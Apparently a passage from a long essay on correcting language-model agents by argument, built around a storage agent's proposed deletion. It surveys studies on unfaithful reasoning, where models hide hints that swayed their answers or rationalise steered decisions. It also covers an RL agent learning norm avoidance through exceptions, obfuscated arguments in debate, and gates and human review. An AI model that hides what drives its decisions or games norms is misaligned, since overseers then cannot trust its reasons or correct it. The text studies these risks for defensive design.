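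Someone also has to write the rules in a form that software can run, and language models are getting good at this. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) had three models translate English descriptions of several protocols into a logic language that tracks when each commitment begins and ends. Each resulting program can monitor a dialogue without calling a language model at every move.

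One of the protocols was for argumentation, with a proponent, an opponent and a third party who declares the winner. The researchers' own version has 24 rules with 61 conditions. They ran both the generated rules and their own on about 100,000 synthetic messages and compared the results. GPT-5's rules achieved a perfect F1 score. That is impressive, although the English descriptions were already very precise, and a company would have to settle the details of its protocol before it could write similar ones.

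Claude sometimes made a mistake in the rule for concessions. The description said that a concession takes effect if it is not objectionable *or* if nobody objects to it, but Claude replaced "or" with "and". In this protocol, a concession is objectionable if it comes at the wrong time. Suppose the storage agent concedes after its turn has ended that the log is incomplete, and nobody objects. The concession should take effect, but under Claude's version it doesn't, so the program wouldn't record that the agent had given up its main premise. The company could catch this mistake by running a few short test dialogues, including one with a late concession, before using the rules.

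## Whether the argument shown governs what the agent does

Software can work out from the recorded moves that the storage agent has lost a dispute, but that alone doesn't save the volume. The case for correcting an agent by argument needs three premises:

1. The argument that the agent displays is the ground of its decision.
2. If an objection defeats that argument, the agent withdraws the decision.
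3. If the agent withdraws the decision, it doesn't carry out the action.

If all three hold, a successful objection changes what the agent does. For a language model agent, all three are open to doubt.

### Reasons written for a decision already made

A language model agent usually writes out some reasoning before it acts. That reasoning might produce the decision, or it might only justify a decision that something else produced. The second case is like that of a manager who dislikes an employee and dismisses him for being late. The lateness may be real, and even a good reason, but if the employee proves he was on time, the manager will look for another reason.

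Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and counted 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these switches, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. The main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other used a keyword search that accepted any clear mention of the hint, and a panel of three models judged the remaining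 cases.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main method (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

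The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. A likely explanation is that the models' reasoning often mentions the professor but then attributes the same answer to other grounds. An objector who read such reasoning would dispute those grounds rather than the professor's actual influence.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and different criteria may explain the difference. Some switches may also have happened by chance, because each question had only one run without a hint. But both studies found models that often didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer.

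The answer shown to the user includes even less about what influenced the model. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the answers may omit the hint because they are short. Either way, if a finance director's message saying "I want this gone by Friday" influenced the storage agent, a lawyer who saw only the agent's summary would probably never find out.

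### When the decision forms

Other experiments examine the model's internal activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call a software tool in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained a simple classifier on activations recorded just before the first word of reasoning. It predicted the decision with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

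The reasoning may still have affected the decision, because some prompts make the right choice obvious from the start. So Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the model's activations to push it towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A push in an unrelated direction reversed none.

The written reasoning then often supported the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The unmodified model generates an explanation that it can't play music. The modified model generates the same observation, followed by the conclusion that it should set the volume to 100. This argument is bad, but refuting it wouldn't remove the modification that caused the decision.

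Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked when an agent's decisions formed. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred direction typically became fixed about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text also contained a clear commitment to an action, the preference almost always settled before that commitment, typically by 523 tokens.

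But the preference changed six times on average before it settled, so this agent did not simply start with a decision and defend it. The text also strongly affected its choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it every time if its preference was still weak, and in 62.5% of cases if it was already at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

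This is encouraging for an objector, because words added to an agent's reasoning can change what it does. It is also slightly worrying, because the added sentence gave no reason. The researchers also made the agent choose immediately after the sentence, so it had no chance to reconsider.

An agent's reasoning can also be plausible without improving its choice. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to put a cool tomato in a microwave. The agent has already picked up the tomato, and its earlier observations largely determine the next step, but it writes a plausible argument for examining the tomato again.

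### What an argument graph guarantees

Dejl and colleagues call explanations drawn from the graphs in systems such as ArgLLM "faithful by construction". This is true of the step from the graph to the decision, because a hidden reason can affect the decision only by changing the graph.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the model chose the arguments and scores. Suppose that, in the earlier example with Unread and Hold, the finance director's message leads the model to give Unread a base score of 0.9 instead of 0.8. This raises Delete from 0.60 to 0.65. The graph correctly shows how the decision follows from the base scores, but it contains nothing about the director or why Unread was given 0.9.

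Those unexplained choices can matter a great deal. Dejl and colleagues tested eight versions of ArgEval, their system for recommending brain tumour treatments, with the same model and clinical guidelines. The versions differed in graph depth, whether they used an argument scheme, and whether the model scored the treatment itself. The share of recommendations that matched the labels ranged from 44% to 85%. Every version was faithful in the sense that its graph determined its recommendations.

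The lawyer can correct a single decision despite this gap. Lowering the score of Unread will affect the decision even if the lawyer doesn't know why the model chose 0.9, whereas the manager's employee can't adjust the manager's dislike. But the model will probably inflate the score again the next time it builds a graph under the same influence, so the correction won't last unless the company keeps the corrected graph.

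### Replacement arguments

The second premise is that defeating the argument withdraws the decision. Jia and Mu (2026) tested something close to this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

Gemma-2-9B followed the altered step to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school maths, 22.3% on general-knowledge exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. Jia and Mu attribute the difference almost entirely to how hard the task is for the model. When they altered only numbers, the rate rose from 3.9% on the grade-school problems to 64.5% on harder arithmetic. A model trained specifically to reason followed the errors less often.

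Ignoring a planted error is good behaviour, but a model that can reach its answer without a step may also keep the answer when an objector refutes that step. On a hard problem, the model is more likely to follow whatever the text contains, which would include a false objection. Deleting an unread volume is probably an easy decision for an agent, so its decision might not change even if the engineer refutes the claim about the log.

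The agent would then need another argument. It could point out that the volume's owner has left the company, then that the volume has an old name, then that similar volumes were unused. Giving another argument can be legitimate, since a good decision can have several independent grounds. An agent that lost its first argument for evacuating a building should be allowed to offer a second. But a language model can produce arguments much faster than people can check them. If each bad argument has a 5% chance of getting past the objectors, at least one of twenty will get through about 64% of the time.

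A few rules would help:

- The agent must state all its grounds when it proposes the deletion. After that, it may answer objections but not add grounds.
- A new ground counts as a new proposal, with fresh notice to everyone and a new waiting period.
- The agent may not reuse a premise it has lost, in this dispute or any other, until somebody produces new evidence for it.
- After two failed proposals for the same volume, a person decides.

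The third rule is the hardest to enforce, because the agent can reword "the log is complete" as "our monitoring covers all services". Software can compare premises by meaning, but a person would have to check the doubtful cases. The first rule could lead the agent to list many weak grounds at the start, so the company should limit how many the agent may submit.

The company can also test whether a premise matters before anyone spends time disputing it. It could rerun the agent from the beginning twenty times, telling it each time that the log omits a service, and count how often it still proposes deletion. If it does so eighteen times, the log wasn't the main ground, and the agent should have to disclose what was. This test requires few resources and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation of its decision. It can miss grounds that back each other up, because removing any one of them would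 leave the decision unchanged.

### From the decision to the action

An agent can also have the right information and take the wrong action. Okcu and colleagues give three examples in which their agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction. They also asked the agent about its surroundings as its preferred action changed. In 66 of the 161 cases in which it switched from a best action to a worse one, all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct, so teaching it more facts wouldn't have fixed these errors.

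*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) judged agents by their actions and ignored their rationales. A hidden formal model checked whether each action was possible in the current state, and an impossible action ended the attempt. Agents could inspect the state at any time, within an overall limit on calls. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it only had to write a plan, but no agent solved more than 40% when it had to carry out the actions itself.

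An agent that acts could always do at least as well by reading the task, writing the full plan and then executing it, so the environment can't explain the drop. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from taking an action whose preconditions weren't met. Adding a critic or a memory of past failures didn't help. Some of the models were older, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer agents may be more careful, but their written plans wouldn't be good evidence of that.

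The storage agent therefore shouldn't be able to delete anything itself. A separate program, the gate, should hold the password for deletions and use it only if the solver accepts the deletion. Just before deleting, the gate should check the access log and the register of legal holds again, because a service might have started using the volume since the dispute ended.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* presents a reference design in which agents classify industrial data, such as readings from a temperature sensor, and argue over which label is right. A human steward can accept, reject, modify or add arguments, and the program recomputes the scores after each change. The program then selects the label with the highest score, and a separate agent explains the result but can't change it. Nothing enters the company's catalogue until the review ends, and an auditor can later recompute the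 result from the stored arguments without running a language model.

In the worked example, a sensor's name suggests that it measures discharged air, but the manual places it where the air is mixed. The two labels start nearly equal, at 0.045 and 0.044. When the steward rejects an argument based only on the name, "mixed air" rises to 0.821. It rises to 1.758 when the steward then adds an argument citing the manual.

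A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can't delete a volume might still be able to overwrite its contents or cancel the account that pays for it. The company has to put every route to the same result behind the gate, and may miss some.

### Corrections that reach later cases

Everything above concerns one volume. In ArgEval, a correction can also affect later cases because the system reuses one general graph for each treatment. Editing an argument in that graph affects every later patient to whom the argument applies.

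Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if challenging part of its mechanism in one case can produce a new mechanism that performs better on other cases. Users can challenge the list of options, the general graphs, the facts extracted about a patient, or the definitions that specify which facts the model should extract.

Their case study starts from a version of ArgEval that they chose for its moderate performance. For one patient, it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. The researchers found a different fault behind each:

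- For the radiotherapy, two arguments correctly favoured a lower dose for elderly patients, but four arguments about the patient's good general condition outweighed them. The researchers raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second until the treatment fell just below 0.5.
- For surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the model hadn't realised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers rewrote the definitions of two facts so that it would.

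These changes raised the label match rate across all 3,240 recommendations from 0.801 to 0.878, or about 250 more matches. The plain model, asked directly, scored 0.8775, about three fewer matches than the corrected graphs.

The large improvement from studying one patient supports the idea that corrections can carry over. But the researchers, who knew the system and the correct labels, made the changes themselves, and no doctor tried to find the faults. The test patients also varied in far fewer ways than real patients do, which made it easy for a correction to spread. Dejl and colleagues built the 360 patients from every combination of five characteristics, so a third had a tumour in the thalamus and half were 75 or 85 years old.

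The label match rate is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", a score from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended", and a score from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended". If the boundaries count as matches, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would score perfectly. A separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments is harder to satisfy this way. It improved too, from 0.965 to 0.978, compared with 0.958 for the plain model.

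Rewriting the definitions fixed an identifiable mistake, but adjusting the scores until the treatment fell below 0.5 produced the desired outcome without establishing what the scores should be. The new scores could harm other patients, because the arguments about good general condition also apply to younger people who may need the higher dose. Dejl and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two changes, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

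In the storage case, the company could keep a general graph for deleting volumes that includes finance's exception for yearly audits. But a model still has to identify which volumes auditors use, and the exception has no effect on a volume whose records don't mention auditors.

### Precedents and training

A system can also reuse corrections as precedents. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* proposes saving reviewed decisions in a library that agents can search when a similar case arises. A precedent affects later decisions less reliably than an edit to a general graph, because the search has to retrieve it and a model then has to turn it into an argument and give it a suitable score.

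Only part of the design has been built. The reference implementation runs the full workflow on a single sensor, with a library of examples supplied in advance. It doesn't yet save new decisions as precedents, and it overwrites an argument if somebody edits it twice. Nobody has measured whether the design improves decisions or reduces the reviewers' work.

A third approach uses arguments to train the agent. In his thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Alcaraz presents π-NoCCHIO, in which an agent learns by trial and error while a "judge" program monitors it. Each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, supplies arguments about when a norm applies. After each action, the judge combines the arguments that fit the situation, computes the grounded extension, and records a violation if the agent has broken a norm that survives.

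The agent learns to predict both its reward and its violations. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one among them with the highest expected reward. In one example, a taxi would get the highest reward by stopping on the road for a waiting customer. Taxis are normally exempt from the ban on stopping, but the exemption does not apply here because there is a parking spot nearby. Driving to the spot at 70 km/h would break the speed limit, so the taxi drives there at 50 km/h.

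In a simulated town on a ten-by-ten grid, the agent learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one. The arguments shaped its behaviour, but the company can remove the judge after training, which protects the parties' private information. The agent then makes its decisions without using the arguments. Investigators can reconnect the judge after an accident to find out which norms applied. That would show whether the action was justified, but not necessarily why the agent took it.

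It also makes new objections hard to act on. An operator can switch an existing norm on or off if the agent was trained with that option, but adding a new norm requires retraining. If the lawyer discovered a new kind of legal hold, a storage agent built this way couldn't account for it until it was retrained.

The judge's handling of ties would also be dangerous for deletions. If the arguments for and against a norm are evenly matched and no ranking of the parties resolves the tie, the norm doesn't count, so breaking it isn't a violation. A storage agent would then be free to delete a volume whenever the arguments over whether a hold applied ended in an unresolved tie.

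Alcaraz also found that the agent could exploit exceptions. In one version of the town, a taxi carrying a passenger could drive fast in the evening because it counted as late. The agent learned to wait until evening to finish the job. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to reduce it. A storage agent that learned from experience might similarly learn to hold its doubtful proposals until the late December holidays, when objections are rare.

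### When a correction has to arrive

A correction is useful only if it arrives before the action becomes irreversible, and the simplest way to gain time is to keep the action reversible for a while. The company could disconnect the volume but keep the data for 30 days, which would cost about $40, or $4 in the archive. If a forgotten service breaks, its owner will complain while the data still exists. This wouldn't reveal that the yearly audit needs the data, so the company should still give notice before it disconnects anything.

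The timing of an objection also matters. In the grid experiment, the added sentence had less effect once the agent's preference was strong. That result comes from one model and a simple task, but it suggests giving the agent any known holds and exceptions before it starts to reason. After a successful objection, the company should have the agent start again with the corrected facts, because the old conclusion can still influence the agent if it continues from its old reasoning.

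Corrections must also apply to decisions the agent has made but not yet carried out. The agent might have 300 deletions scheduled for tonight when the engineer shows, in a dispute about the fifth, that the log is incomplete. The company can stop the other deletions that rely on the log only if it has recorded which premises each decision uses. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* proposes something similar for precedents. If a reviewer withdraws one, the system would flag every decision that relied on it.

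### Who may change the rule for everyone

Almost anyone with a relevant fact should be able to pause one deletion, because a mistaken pause does little harm. But a global correction can affect thousands of decisions and people who took no part in the dispute. Even if the engineer shows that one volume is in use, the 90-day rule may still be right.

The company could let anyone propose a global correction but require approval from whoever is responsible for the subject, so that the lawyer approves rules about holds and the engineers approve claims about the log. Before approving a correction, they should rerun past decisions with it and see which ones change. A stored graph makes this easy. If a proposed exception would have saved three volumes that people later needed and 900 that nobody missed, it is probably too broad.

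Some harmful corrections will be mistakes. A steward who misreads a manual can create a precedent that puts the wrong label on every unit of the same model. Others may be deliberate. An employee who wants to destroy evidence could propose a rule that old email archives count as unused, then let the agent delete the evidence along with thousands of harmless volumes.

Changes that permit more deletions should therefore need stronger evidence and a second person's approval, while changes that prevent deletions can take effect at once and be reviewed later. Extra caution also causes problems, because old exceptions accumulate and privacy law may require the company to delete some data. Every exception should have an owner and a review date.

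Alcaraz faces a similar trade-off with the operator's switch, which lets a person correct the agent but could also let an attacker who gains access turn norms off. He suggests protecting the most sensitive norms so that nobody can switch them, but then nobody can quickly correct a protected norm that turns out to be wrong. The storage agent could instead let anyone on duty turn on a ban on deletion, but require the lawyer and a second person to turn it off.

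## Whether people can find the faulty step

A company can build the gate, the solver and the dialogue rules and still lose the volume, because somebody has to raise the right objection. For the engineer, that takes three abilities:

- understanding the agent's argument well enough to know what depends on what;
- locating the error, which here is the premise that the log is complete;
- stating the objection so that the system counts it against that premise.

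People can have one of these abilities without the others. A manager may follow every step of the argument for deletion and see nothing wrong, because nothing on the screen mentions the audit. The lawyer may know that the deletion is wrong without having read the argument, and then type "Legal says no". This objection is correct, but the system may have no way to use it. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether people understand the argument and can find errors in it, and have hardly tested whether they can state a usable objection.

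### Understanding the agent

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue system called DR-HAI, or DR-Arg in a later version. The user can query a statement or argue against it. The agent can support a statement the user has queried, or argue against the user's arguments. A participant who has nothing to add says "understand".

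In the user study, 97 people tried to find out why a new home robot was offline. The causes included an outdated app and an expired licence. One group read a single explanation that a program had tailored to their assumed knowledge. The other group chose from four ready-made questions and could stop whenever they liked. Everyone then took a four-question quiz and rated the interaction.

| Group | People | Correct answers (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
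|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

That difference is very large, but the comparison is odd. Each quiz question had four options, so guessing would give an average of 1. People who read the single explanation did much worse than that, probably because the explanation left out what the quiz covered and some wrong answers looked plausible. The dialogue group received more information as well as a different format. People in that group also chose how many questions to ask, so the keenest may have scored best anyway.

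DR-HAI's aim is also the opposite of correction, since it tries to make the user understand the agent's decision, even if the user still disagrees with it. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue succeeds in this sense, because the user can always add the agent's arguments to their picture of what the agent knows and drop whatever conflicts with them. Their worked example counts as a success even though the agent has no answer to the user's last objection, and the user would be winning under Prakken's rules for persuasion. Nothing in the procedure changes the agent's own beliefs, so a lawyer could finish such a dialogue understanding why the agent is about to delete the evidence, but without having changed its decision.

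### Finding a planted error

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, and students had to judge whether each solution was correct and name any faulty step.

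| Format | Correct verdict (%) | Exact step found (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

The verdicts on whether each solution was correct are a weak test, because a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. Naming the faulty step is a better test, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random choice would be right at most a quarter of the time. Students with plain text missed about a third of the errors, and those with the graph missed about 15%.

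It isn't clear that the graph itself produced the better results. All three interactive formats added a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps, and their verdict scores didn't differ significantly. No pair of formats differed significantly in time either. The paper also reports the same test statistic for verdicts, error-finding and time, which is probably a mistake.

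*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison because its text and argument graphs had the same content. Each of 204 participants answered 15 questions, read a language model's reasoning about each one, and could then change their answer. The questions were verbal logic puzzles for some participants and visual pattern puzzles for others. For five of the questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer. The table shows how the results with graphs differed from those with text, in percentage points.

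| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the model's was wrong | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| The same, on hard questions only | +18.2 | Also worse |
| Followed the model's wrong answer | −14.4 | No significant difference reported |

On easy verbal puzzles, the graph made no reliable difference. On visual puzzles, it hurt performance at both levels of difficulty and made people reject correct reasoning more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that an abstract graph helps when the problem consists of logical dependencies but hinders people when they have to check details in a picture. The storage argument is mostly verbal, so a graph should suit it. An objection that depends on reading a usage chart might be easier to make on the chart itself.

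These results probably overstate how well people would check an agent in real use. The students in the maths study knew they were looking for errors and soon found plenty. If 95% of an agent's deletions are correct, its reviewers have much less reason to stay alert.

The planted errors were also ones that a careful reader could detect from the material provided. But the finance department's newest employee could not learn about the yearly audit by reading carefully. Wang and colleagues examined 60 graphs that supported wrong answers and classed 17% as missing important evidence. That evidence was in the puzzle questions, whereas in the storage case the missing evidence may exist only in somebody's memory.

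### Choosing between two AIs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI opponent can point out what people miss. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might have to choose between two statements about US policy in the 1970s: that it restricted an existing market, or that it supported exploratory research. Participants chose a statement, saw an AI argue, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

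| Experiment | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about the question itself | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate about a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant. It comes from one of the five experiments, with about 90 participants, judging by the percentages. Its participants also started ten points below those with the adviser, so they had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The study is good evidence that debate helped people who started out badly informed, but weaker evidence that debate is better than an adviser.

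Language models gained less consistently from judging the same debates. With no beliefs added to its prompt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some models did better when the researchers first gave them a true or false general belief, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 50.3% to 60.1%. A company therefore can't assume that a cheap model will be an adequate judge just because people benefit from reading debates.

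Judging a debate requires much less than making an objection. The judge picks one of two statements and would be right half the time by guessing. One debater's job is always to defend the true statement, find the weakness in the other side's case and put it into words. The judge doesn't have to name a faulty step or supply a fact, and can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

The experiment with one adviser is closer to the storage dispute. The adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Judges did no better afterwards, although Carro and colleagues report that the judges became more confident. That is a bad sign for an engineer who can talk only to the agent, though an engineer who knows about the billing service has an advantage those participants lacked.

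### Flaws that neither side can locate

Even an expert opponent may know a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument goes wrong. Suppose the agent takes 200 steps to infer from billing records, network traffic and old configuration files that nobody uses the volume. Each step looks reasonable. The engineer suspects an error, but neither the engineer nor the agent can find it. If the rules require the engineer to name the faulty step, the engineer loses.

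This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Letting the engineer say "there must be a mistake somewhere" wouldn't solve it, because people could say the same about a sound argument of that length, and a judge who can't check all 200 steps can't tell the two cases apart. An agent trained to win disputes might learn to produce such arguments even if nobody intended it, because long arguments would lose less often.

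Carro and colleagues mention a remedy, prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, so it doesn't have to know which one is false. The prover then disputes the probability given to one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process on that claim.

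In the storage case, an estimator might give each of the 200 steps a 99.5% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37%, which is far too low to justify deleting data. The estimator can therefore resist the argument without finding the flaw.

The remedy depends on stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion. The 200-step chain isn't stable, because raising each step's chance of being correct from 99.5% to 99.9% raises the chance that they all are from 37% to 82%, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. For arguments that are stable, the honest side can win with about as much computing as its opponent. But this is a mathematical result about idealised AI debaters, so it doesn't show that an engineer could take the estimator's role.

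The finance department can challenge the decision more easily if it has its own evidence, because it doesn't then need to find the faulty step. Showing that auditors read the volume last March would be a good argument against the conclusion "nobody uses this volume". A protocol should therefore accept rebuttals of the conclusion as well as objections to particular steps, although a rebuttal corrects only this decision and leaves the hidden mistake in place. The company could also limit the length of arguments for irreversible actions, and refuse an action if the agent can't make its case within the limit.

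### Confidence and unequal skill

People can't reliably tell which presentation helps them catch errors, so a satisfaction survey can favor the wrong interface. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants given verbal puzzles caught more errors with graphs than with text, but found the graphs less satisfying and more demanding. Participants given visual puzzles found the graphs more satisfying and more helpful than text, but caught fewer errors with them and spent less time on each question (28.2 seconds, compared with 36.7 for text).

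In debates on the PERSUASIO platform, the speakers whom audiences found most persuasive didn't always win under the formal rules. Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, since a model can sound confident, warm and empathetic without being competent. For the storage agent, a plain list of premises with links to the records is probably safer than a friendly paragraph. The company can also ask people what they know about a volume before showing them the agent's argument, so that a tidy case doesn't discourage them from mentioning the audit.

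The benefit of graphs also depends on the reader. On verbal puzzles, graphs mainly helped people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, and the others did about as well with text. Those same people also became more likely to reject correct reasoning when they saw graphs, so they may raise more false objections as well as more true ones. The samples probably overstate how well the general public would do. Everyone in the robot study had at least an undergraduate education, and the maths study had university students check school problems.

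An objector who is bad at reading graphs may still be the only person who knows about the legal hold, which is a reason not to require that skill before considering an objection. The lawyer should be able to report the hold in a sentence and let the company work out which premise it affects.

Groups can compensate for some differences in skill. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. But voting is the wrong method when only one person knows the relevant fact, such as a lawyer who is the only one to have heard of a court order.

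### Stating a usable objection

Participants in experiments often don't have to put their objections into words. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), an AI assistant argued about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. The 184 participants included in the analysis replied by choosing one of three ready-made counterarguments, for up to five rounds. This shows that people can take part in such an exchange, but not that they could have thought of the counterarguments themselves.

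Ready-made objections are still a reasonable design for common cases. The storage agent could offer buttons for "the log is wrong", "people use this rarely" and "we have to keep this", and each would automatically attach to the right part of the argument. The buttons wouldn't cover objections the designer hadn't expected, so the agent must also offer a box for free text.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a richer set of tools. The system uses a language model to divide documents into claims, evidence, the rules that make the evidence relevant, and exceptions. People can add or relabel these parts, mark them as doubtful, or set evidence aside to see what still supports the claim. The system flags any earlier summary that a change has made out of date.

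In one demonstration, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. Sixteen pieces of evidence support the claim and four oppose it, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice. The weak point is the step from mice to people, which none of the papers states. The system displays that step as an inferred rule, so the researcher can object to it. The storage agent could display "a volume that nobody has read for 90 days is unused" in the same way.

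Vink and colleagues wrote this scenario themselves and didn't measure how often users find such a step. They also collected feedback from four professionals, who distinguished the role of a piece of evidence from its standing, which depends on things like its source and date. For example, a lawyer may want to say that a court order outranks an old register entry. If the system offers only "attack this premise", the lawyer has to present that point about authority as a dispute about a fact.

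### Help from a second model

A second language model could look for errors for the objector. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that checks a model's written reasoning sentence by sentence. It compares factual statements with web sources and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It then displays the suspect sentences and everything that depends on them.

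On 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for a simple prompt to GPT-5. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors, compared with 43% for the prompt. If an argument contained ten errors, a tool with those rates would find eight and raise about 18 false alarms. People would still have to check all 26 flagged sentences, but that is much less work than checking hundreds.

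It would probably do worse on the storage argument. The solver flags any step that relies on an unstated assumption, so it would flag every defeasible rule, including the good ones. The fact-checker flags statements it finds no source for, so it would flag nearly everything about a company's private servers. A useful helper would need access to the company's records and would have to check whether an exception applies, not just whether a step is logically certain.

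In interviews, 16 users rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. Chen and colleagues do not report how many errors the users found with and without it. One user said finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

A helper could also interview the objector. It might ask the lawyer whether they know of any reason to keep this volume that the log wouldn't show, then draft an objection from the answer for the lawyer to confirm. In GroundWork, the model's suggestions likewise don't change the argument until a person accepts them. Without this safeguard, the helper could turn "I think there may be a hold" into "there is a hold", and the agent would then refute something the lawyer never said.

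The helper should probably be a different model from the agent, so that it is less likely to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judge panels provide some evidence for this. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied judges also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Adding models does not always help people, either. Participants who discussed a question with two models, one arguing for each side, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant gain.

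### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments let people object to an agent's plan in their own words and then checked what the agent did. Vasileiou and colleagues want evaluations to test how quickly and easily people can correct mistakes, and whether people and AI together make fewer errors and give sounder reasons than either alone.

The test suggested earlier for argument graphs, which mixes wrong and correct decisions, could be extended to agents' plans. Participants would play the engineer, the finance officer and the lawyer. Some plans would be wrong because of a visible error, some because of a fact that only one participant has, and the rest would be sound. For each plan, the researchers would record:

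- whether the participant can predict what would change if a given premise were false;
- which step the participant marks as faulty, if any;
- whether the system attaches the participant's own wording to the right place;
- whether the agent then carries out the action;
- how long all this takes, including time spent on false alarms.

Recording the result of each stage would show which one needs fixing. If 80 of 100 objectors mark the right step but the system files only 40 of their objections correctly, a clearer graph won't help much. If only 20 mark the right step but 90 can state the fact that makes the plan wrong, the company should stop asking people to find the step.

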